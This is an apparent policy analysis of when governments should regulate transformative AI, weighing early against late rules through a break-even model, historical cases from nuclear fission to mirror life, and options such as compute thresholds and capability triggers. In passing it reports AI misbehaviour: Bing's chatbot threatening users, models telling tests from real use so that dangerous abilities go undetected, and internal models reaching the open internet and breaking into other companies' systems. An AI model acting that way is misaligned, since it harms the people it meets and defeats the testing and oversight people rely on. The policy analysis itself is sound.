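Many opponents of early regulation want stronger evidence first. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, 17 researchers including Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

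*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the standard of evidence should depend on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain model. Process rules set procedures developers must follow, such as registering the model or reporting accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge.

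Waiting may not produce the evidence, because developers hold most of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a full account of the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents could help an opponent in court. Testing is also getting less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

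Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as independent risk assessments, records of compute use and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the original article did not disclose. Policymakers should know this, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it, which weakens their case. Their distinction still answers much of the objection, because a government can require reports without knowing what the breakthrough will be. But reports cannot stop a dangerous project unless somebody has the power to act on them.

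### What early rules cost

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the general case against precaution in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that courts and regulators should deal with harms as they appear. If governments base policy on the worst case, he says, the best case will never happen. This approach has worked well for many products, but it requires that harms be repairable and that institutions have time to react. Anyone who accepts the first two premises has already denied that AI meets those conditions.

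Kapoor and Narayanan make a more specific argument about cost. They do not reject every precaution, but they want a stronger justification for measures they call extraordinary. A measure is more extraordinary if it has more of these features:

- It restricts people because of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts companies that make a tool, when the harm would come from people who misuse it.
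- It avoids the normal legislative process, for example through an emergency order.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, where the basic techniques are widely known and other developers can match the leaders within months. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, then online access to companies' models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such measures how far they would go.

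Barnett would answer that chips are the bottleneck. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of them, so he is right about that stage. Kapoor and Narayanan are right about finished models, which are easy to copy and need few chips to run. The two sides therefore disagree partly about timing, because Barnett wants governments to act before a dangerous model exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience as an alternative, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could pay for security testing in hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They work best against misuse by people, and it's less clear how they would help if a company lost control of a superintelligent system.

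Resilience also takes time to build, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on all three. If the transition is short, governments must build resilience beforehand too. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting developers early, not to all early action.

Regulation could also lead to capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it. In 2023, LeCun accused leading AI companies of seeking this in the name of safety, because expensive rules would keep out smaller rivals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses information capture, in which companies influence regulators through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Early rules are vulnerable to capture because companies know so much more than governments, but late rules might be more so.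 Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power as the technology improves, and officials writing rules in an emergency would depend even more on what those companies told them.

### Does faster progress call for slower adoption?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns more about the danger over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can make slower adoption the better choice. Economists usually expect the opposite, that a more productive technology should be adopted faster.

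A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose adopting a technology now instead of next year is worth 1. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and impossible to remove once in use, but waiting a year would reveal the danger. If the technology improves slowly and the eventual damage would be 10, the expected loss from adopting now is 0.5, so adopting is better. If it improves quickly and the damage would be 40, the expected loss is 2, so waiting is better. The benefit of the extra year is the same in both cases because the technology has only just appeared.

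This gives governments a reason for caution regardless of how long they take to pass a law, provided that the damage would be hard to reverse and society would learn something useful while it waits. But the model describes businesses adopting a technology across the economy. It applies less well to a breakthrough that a company develops and uses internally within three months, which would leave little time to learn anything.

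### A break-even calculation

The four premises trade off against one another, and a small model shows how. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let:

- p be the chance that the transition outruns the response
- e be the chance that early rules fit well enough to prevent the harm
- w be the same chance for late rules, which is higher because their authors know more
- k be the chance that early rules block better ones later
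- H be the harm that a fitting rule would avoid
- c be the cost of having rules early

If the transition outruns the response, late rules never arrive. Early rules then avoid e × H of harm on average, and waiting avoids none. If the government does have time to respond, waiting avoids w × H. Early rules do just as well if better ones replace them, but with probability k they stay in place and avoid only e × H. The average loss from acting early in this case is k × (w − e) × H. Early rules are therefore the better choice if:

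p × e × H > c + (1 − p) × k × (w − e) × H

Suppose early rules have a 30% chance of fitting, late rules have a 70% chance, and early rules have a 20% chance of blocking better ones. If early rules cost nothing, the condition becomes 0.3p > 0.08(1 − p), so they are the better choice when p is above about 0.21. The table shows how this break-even value changes under other assumptions, with w kept at 0.7.

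| Chance early rules fit (e) | Chance they block better ones (k) | No cost | Cost is 5% of H | Cost is 10% of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

If a government sees a 50% chance that the transition will take less than two years, and it would need at least two years to pass the new statute required to respond, its p is at least 0.5. That is above every figure in the first two rows. Someone who expects change over decades, as Narayanan does, would choose a p close to zero and reject nearly all of these early rules. A government that already had suitable emergency powers could respond faster, so its p would also be lower.

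An enormous H makes the cost c unimportant by comparison, but a bad early rule that blocks a better one also does damage in proportion to H, so the size of H alone does not settle the question. Even if the harm were human extinction, the break-even value in the second row would still be 0.21. A rule passes the test at every p above zero only if it can never block a better one (k = 0) and costs almost nothing.

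It is therefore important that governments can replace early rules easily. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors proposed requirements that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it doesn't. Such triggers would reduce the harm from misjudging speed, though they could still be tied to the wrong measure. There is some evidence that AI law need not be hard to change. The EU took about seven months to delay part of its AI Act, and California legislators drew on the failed SB 1047 to write SB 53. Neither case involved repealing an established system of rules, which would be harder.

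The model also holds p fixed, but some early rules could change it. Suppose p is 0.4 and the other numbers are those in the second row. The substantive early rule then avoids 7.2% of H on average, before costs. If the government instead adopts only a reporting requirement, it prevents no harm directly, but officials get earlier warning and p falls to 0.3. Late rules then arrive in time more often, which avoids an extra 7% of H, almost as much as the substantive rule avoids.

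### When speed does not settle the matter

Rules made before a breakthrough can affect it only if it depends on something they can regulate, such as compute. The amount of compute a breakthrough needs therefore matters as much as how fast it happens.

| | Needs a large data centre | Needs only a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast transition** | Few developers to regulate; early rules could achieve the most, if rivals accept them too | Rules on chips achieve little; safety research and resilience have to come first |
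| **Slow transition** | Governments can wait for evidence before restricting developers; reporting and security rules may still be worthwhile | Governments have time to adapt, but compute thresholds stop working |

The case for early rules is strongest when the transition is fast and needs a large data centre. Even then, a country or company that holds back may let a rival go first. Conitzer models this as a game in which each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 but causes expected damage of r to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r, compared with 0 if neither starts.

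When r is between 0.5 and 1, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the players need an enforceable agreement to escape it. When r is above 1, starting hurts even the player who starts, so a player who understands the danger will hold back without a rule.

The answer changes if two attempts are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because both would fail for the same reason. With r above 1, each player should then start only if it expects the other to start. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. The neighbours mainly need assurance about each other's plans, which is much easier to arrange than punishment. Nobody knows the value of r, or therefore which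 of these agreements governments would need. A rule could still help by defining a clear line, since companies might otherwise begin recursive self-improvement gradually, without ever deciding to.

If the breakthrough needs few chips, most of these rules would have little effect. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train superintelligence once the new method was known. Tracking every giant data centre would help governments only slightly. The dangerous work beforehand would be researchers testing small models and publishing their results, and Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this that the idea isn't worth discussing.

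He also worries that campaigns against language models could backfire. Researchers who want to replace these models often describe their own methods as more controllable or robust, so they can present their work as the safe alternative. He still sees some value in modest steps, such as telling companies that they may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. A group with a large lead and a secret algorithm could go more slowly, but he expects this to gain months at best. His priority is to do the safety research before the new method looks important.

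Byrnes's argument is awkward for supporters of early regulation because the kind of breakthrough that would leave governments the least time might also be the hardest to regulate. Barnett largely agrees. He writes that if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He concludes that restraining progress for more than a few months would require restrictions on some AI research. LeCun opposes such restrictions, and Byrnes considers them unrealistic.

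Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes leaves more room for regulation. If the first working version needs a very large cluster, as he expects, rules on large data centres could apply to it until training became cheap. That would take a year or so, which is too short to pass most new laws, so the rules would help only if they already existed.

Even if progress is slow, governments have reasons to regulate AI that don't depend on speed. An opinion piece in TIME in autumn 2024 called for transparency and mandatory security at the leading AI companies, and said these measures would make sense even if AGI were impossible. It cited William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, who had told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise say that people on both sides of the debate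 about AI's speed support transparency requirements and outside audits.

A slow transition could still include a sudden fall in the cost of training. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments rely mainly on nonproliferation, a single discovery that sharply cuts this cost could cause instability, and that the damage would be greater if governments had neglected resilience.

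## What happened when other technologies were regulated early?

The break-even calculation depends on how often early rules fit the technology that eventually arrives, and how often they block better ones. Nobody has measured either for AI. The evidence from other technologies comes from a handful of famous cases, which cannot establish a rate. AI Impacts has collected cases of early efforts to address new risks, but so far it has examined only how well each case fits the collection, not whether the effort succeeded.

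| Technology | Idea | First worked | First binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1933 | 1945 | 1946 in the US, 1970 internationally |
| Recombinant DNA (joining DNA from different organisms) | Early 1970s | 1972–73 | 1976, for US government-funded research |
| Blinding laser weapons | By 1973 | Prototypes by 1995 | 1998 |
| Growing human embryos in a laboratory for 14 days | By 1984 | 12 to 13 days in 2016 | 1990 in the UK |
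| Babies edited with CRISPR | 2012 | 2018 | 2003 in China |
| Crops edited with CRISPR | 2012 | 2013 | 2001 in the EU |
| Mirror life | By 1992 | Not yet | None |

### Nuclear weapons

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If the atoms of some element each released two neutrons after absorbing one, every reaction could set off two more, and the energy released would grow extremely fast. The idea came five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*).

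Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, finds it unclear whether he wanted to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, and concludes that the patent did neither. The patent described reactions that would not have worked. According to a US government history from OSTI, Szilard suspected that beryllium might be the element he needed. A 1934 rule restricting beryllium would not have covered uranium, the element that turned out to work.

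In 1935 Leo Szilard suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart quotes his prediction that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction he proposed was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

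Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium with neutrons in Germany in December 1938, and by mid-March 1939 groups in Paris and New York had found that fission itself releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to delay publishing. Several leading British and American physicists agreed, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

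Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and worried about losing credit and funding. An American press report also wrongly suggested that a Washington group had already announced the Paris team's main result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart concludes that publication led to official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

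A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked. In June 1940, as France fell to the German army, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, with no government involvement. Enrico Fermi had already agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare alternative, deuterium.

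Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. Grace is more cautious and thinks that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it was far behind the American one for other reasons too.

Physicists understood the main principles of the atomic bomb by 1940, but building one took five more years. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. More than 80% of the money went to two sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium.

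This dependence on heavy industry gave governments something to control after the first bombs were built. In 1946 Congress put American nuclear materials under a civilian commission, but an American plan for international control failed at the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first explosion, and by then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. These rules helped limit the number of nuclear powers but came too late to prevent an arms race.

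### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences publicly asked researchers to suspend a large category of experiments. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, such a moratorium on basic research was unprecedented, and it worked. About 150 scientists and physicians met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and graded experiments by risk. They kept the most dangerous ones off-limits and allowed others under suitable containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

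The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these grades into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound researchers who took federal money, while companies followed them voluntarily. As experiments continued without revealing any special hazard, the NIH relaxed the rules substantially in 1978 and several times after that. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made with the technique.

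The early rules were stricter than they needed to be, but they delayed most research only briefly. The feared harm never appeared, so nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented an accident. The case is better evidence that scientists can pause their research and that an agency can loosen rules as it learns. Agreement was also easier because the organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people.

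Few other fields have followed this path. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until a meeting can sort out the issues. It counts at least two, and several other possible cases.

### Blinding lasers

The convention under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years also produced a ban on blinding lasers. Sweden first proposed the ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Laser Focus World). The convention's members adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1996). In January 1998, Hungary became the twentieth country to ratify it, which brought it into force six months later (ICRC, *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law*, 1998). The ban became law 25 years after Sweden's proposal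 and less than three years after its adoption.

The Red Cross had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is narrower and bans the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and mark targets, even though these can blind people by accident.

The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up very little. The US Defense Department had announced its own policy against these weapons six weeks before the vote. By contrast, the United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that the same conference was supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines but failed to finish. Landmines were already widely used, so restricting them meant removing weapons that armies relied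 on.

No army has openly adopted blinding lasers since the protocol banned them. The ban probably helped, but armies may simply have found the weapons less useful than their inventors hoped.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. Researchers could now study human embryos outside the body, and the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 1984 report proposed limiting research to an embryo's first 14 days of development. Parliament wrote this limit into law in 1990. Research must stop earlier if the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's main axis, appears before then. The 1990 Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose head, Peter Thompson, says the Act closely follows the report's outlines.

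Warnock defended the precise number on practical grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). An inspector could check a laboratory's records without having to decide when a human life begins.

For most of its history, the 14-day limit did not restrict research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). Several groups have since reached 12 or 13 days, and the limit now prevents work that scientists want to do. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a new maximum of 30 days. It found that the extra time could help researchers improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. The regulator would approve and enforce a separate time limit for each project.

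Changing the law is slow because only Parliament can do it. The HFEA proposed reforms to the Act in 2023, and PoliticsHome reported that the government had not formally responded. Agreeing on a new limit is also difficult. Greely suggests the first four or five weeks, because embryos of that age are very hard to obtain from miscarriages or abortions. The rule for embryos did not anticipate embryo models, which scientists make without fertilising an egg, and Greely treats them as a separate problem.

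Still, the limit kept research within publicly agreed bounds for more than three decades, which makes it the clearest success among the early rules compared here.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child from the project was born later.

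Chinese health ministry rules had prohibited using gene-edited human embryos to start a pregnancy since 2003. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had also called it irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions. The rule was clear and the act was easy to recognise, but a small team could do the work in secret with widely available tools, and the world learned of it only after the births. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

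This rule failed because the violation was not detected in time, not because the rule was badly written. The consequences stayed limited because edited children cannot multiply in a laboratory or spread across the world. If a technology can copy itself, a single violation could cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

### Gene-edited crops in the EU

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms requires a risk assessment and official approval before anyone grows them. Legislators were thinking mainly of plants with genes from other species. They exempted older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation and chemicals, because breeders had long used them safely.

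CRISPR arrived 11 years later and let breeders change a plant's own genes without leaving foreign DNA behind. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive covered plants made with these newer methods. A breeder therefore had to go through the full approval process to make one deliberate change, but could avoid it by using radiation to mutate the plant's genes at random.

Approval of a gene-edited crop could take more than 10 years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). People disagree about how strictly governments should regulate edited crops, but safety can hardly justify regulating them more strictly than crops bred through random mutation, which is less precise.

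The EU began work on a replacement in 2021. The Council adopted it on 21 April 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems*, 2026), and Parliament voted on it on 17 June (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how breeders made them. One category of edited plants will count as equivalent to conventional ones. OFI Magazine, a trade publication, expects two more years of preparation, so the new rules should apply from about mid-2028, a decade after the court ruling.

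An early rule can therefore block a better one for a long time.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that one could be developed in 10 to 30 years.

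*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the 38 scientists who wrote it had previously held creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not stop them either, and the bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections.

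Adamala and colleagues do not think laboratory safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but once the bacterium existed, others could remove that dependence fairly easily. Barnett makes a similar argument about deleting a dangerous AI model. Adamala and colleagues therefore want governments to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, because it may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

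The appeal had quick results. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also says there is still time to prevent the risks.

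Governments have been slower to make binding rules. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Britain's public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* describes a dispute over mirror ribosomes, the cell's machines for making proteins. Some researchers want to use them to make useful molecules, while others think they are too close to a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, wants a line far enough back that crossing it slightly would not be dangerous. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the main risk. He says short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics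 should still work.

Researchers have given up little through this restraint so far. Oehm says that mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and have few uses, so researchers can give up the bacteria and keep most of the benefits. Nobody yet knows whether the agreement would hold once someone was able to build the bacteria.

### How far AI resembles these cases

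Early restraint worked best when few people could carry out the activity, others could easily recognise it, and waiting did little harm. Mistaken rules did less damage when an agency could revise them quickly.

| Case | Few actors | Recognisable act | Low cost of waiting | Easy to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
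| 14-day limit | Yes | Yes | Until about 2016 | No |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Yes, but easy to hide | Yes | Partly |
| EU law on gene-edited crops | No | Often not | No | No |
| Mirror life | So far | Disputed | Yes | No binding rule yet |
| The most advanced AI | For now | Large training runs, but not discoveries | No | Depends on the law |

Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, which would make early rules easier to enforce, but other groups can soon catch up.

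A large training run is also fairly easy to recognise. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, a compute threshold gives inspectors a number to check, so they don't have to decide whether a model is intelligent. But it shares a weakness with the EU's law on genetically modified crops, because both regulate how a product is made rather than what it can do. A researcher could find a much more efficient learning method without exceeding the threshold.

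The biggest difference between AI and the successful cases is how much people would give up by waiting. Developers cannot easily drop the dangerous part and keep the useful part, because a model that is good at research could speed up both medicine and the building of its successor. Companies and countries also expect to lose money or power if a rival builds such a model first.

In this respect, advanced AI resembles fission in 1939 more than mirror life. Joliot's team had much the same reasons for refusing to wait as AI companies have now, including doubt that competitors would comply. American physicists accepted secrecy a year later, after the war had made the danger obvious to them. AI companies' commercial secrecy may likewise slow the spread of a breakthrough, but it also hides it from governments.

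Legislators have the most control over how easy a rule is to revise. The NIH loosened its DNA guidelines after two and a half years because it could change them itself, whereas the EU needed both the Council and Parliament to pass a new law to change its rules.

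## What rules could be written before anyone knows what the breakthrough is?

Legislators who want to act early must choose what to regulate. The simplest rule is based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, but a breakthrough could make it obsolete by changing how many operations a given capability needs. Other rules apply to companies, model capabilities, AI-run research or chips.

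### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models then apply. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later refinement as well as the original training. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 US Senate bill that also uses a compute threshold. Developers above it would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them.

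Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer knows before training roughly how much compute it will use, but can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. Large training runs also need thousands of chips, which leave sales records and use a lot of electricity.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same capability. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency improves r-fold a year, the capability will need 10²⁶/rᵗ FLOP after t years. The requirement therefore falls tenfold every 1/log₁₀(r) years.

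| Annual gain in efficiency | Time to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to fall to 8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4.1 years |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 13.5 months | 2.3 years |

Eight chips can do about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. The 60-fold rate, the higher of Scher's catch-up estimates, is a better guide to when others could copy a capability than to when the first developer will reach it.

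A regulator can lower the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, but the rule then covers more developers. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, which few companies can afford. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.4 million, which some university groups could afford. The lower threshold also covers models trained with older, less efficient methods, which are no more dangerous than before, so inspectors have to check more harmless developers.

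Regulators can plan for this erosion if gains are steady and they have the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. In California, a state agency has to review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

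A new learning method could immediately make compute thresholds useless. Byrnes expects training AGI to take a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 500 times less than the EU threshold and 5,000 times less than California's. The inefficient first version that Greenblatt imagines would take 10²⁷ FLOP and exceed both thresholds, so the law might cover the first such system but miss successors that need less compute.

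Thresholds also work poorly for AI-run research because they apply to finished training runs, not to the experiments that make the next run more efficient. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing laws on the size of pre-training runs while companies were turning to reasoning instead.

### Rules for large developers

Regulators could avoid repeatedly revising a compute threshold by regulating companies according to their size. The leading developers are likely to stay large even if each model takes less compute to train.

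A draft bill in the US House of Representatives took this approach in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would apply to advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before deploying a new model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Independent organisations licensed by CAISI would audit them.

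The sponsors introduced a version of these rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with duties that increase with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists compute, revenue and spending thresholds. A spending threshold could cover a well-funded start-up that has no revenue yet. A new Commerce Department official could raise all three thresholds by regulation, which would spare smaller companies as the industry grew. As algorithms become more efficient, the official would instead need the power to lower the compute threshold.

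Whether a law would still work after a breakthrough depends on how it combines these tests. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. If such a company discovered how to train a far more capable model with 10²⁴ operations, the new model would fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, even though the company was just as large. A rule would keep working in this case only if company size were enough on its own to trigger it.

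Rules based on company size would work well for steady gains and for AI-run research, which for now takes place mainly in a few large companies. They would miss a small group that found a new method, unless a large company bought the group or copied its work. But exempting small companies partly answers LeCun's complaint that safety rules keep out smaller rivals.

### Capability triggers

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a model shows a certain ability. Researchers call this an "if-then" commitment.

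*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out an early version. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, and other developers learn of the result so that they can pause related work. The developers then study the ability, prepare safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

This trigger would still work if training became a thousand times cheaper, because it depends on what the model can do. But somebody has to test the model, and a small group with a new method might not know about the commitment or might ignore it. Testing also comes late if, as Barnett argues, creating a catastrophically dangerous model is already almost impossible to undo.

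A more immediate problem is that companies often judge for themselves whether their models have met a trigger. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research in July, when Anthropic said they had not. Crossing a threshold may force a company to delay a product, which gives it a reason to interpret unclear results in its own favour. The wording of triggers usually leaves room for this, because a term like "substantial acceleration" is much harder to define than a number of computing operations.

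Outside evaluators could reduce the conflict of interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators stationed inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They would be less likely to miss an internal advance than an agency that reads quarterly reports, but they would still need permission to tell the government what they found.

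Evaluators would also need a standard for how much risk is too much. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that a company may impose no more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. In principle, this would reward developers for choosing a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient, which no compute threshold does. But two competent assessors could give very different figures for the same model, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on whose judgement the government accepted.

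The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The cap would slow AI-run research that depends on large experiments, but it would do much less to delay a method that needs only small ones.

### Reporting on AI-run research

Under existing state laws, governments learn little about how far companies have automated their research. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that in July its internal models had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems.

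Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a developer to report an internal model that had shown, without being prompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI.

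OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI measure recursive self-improvement itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Progress suggests several things to measure:

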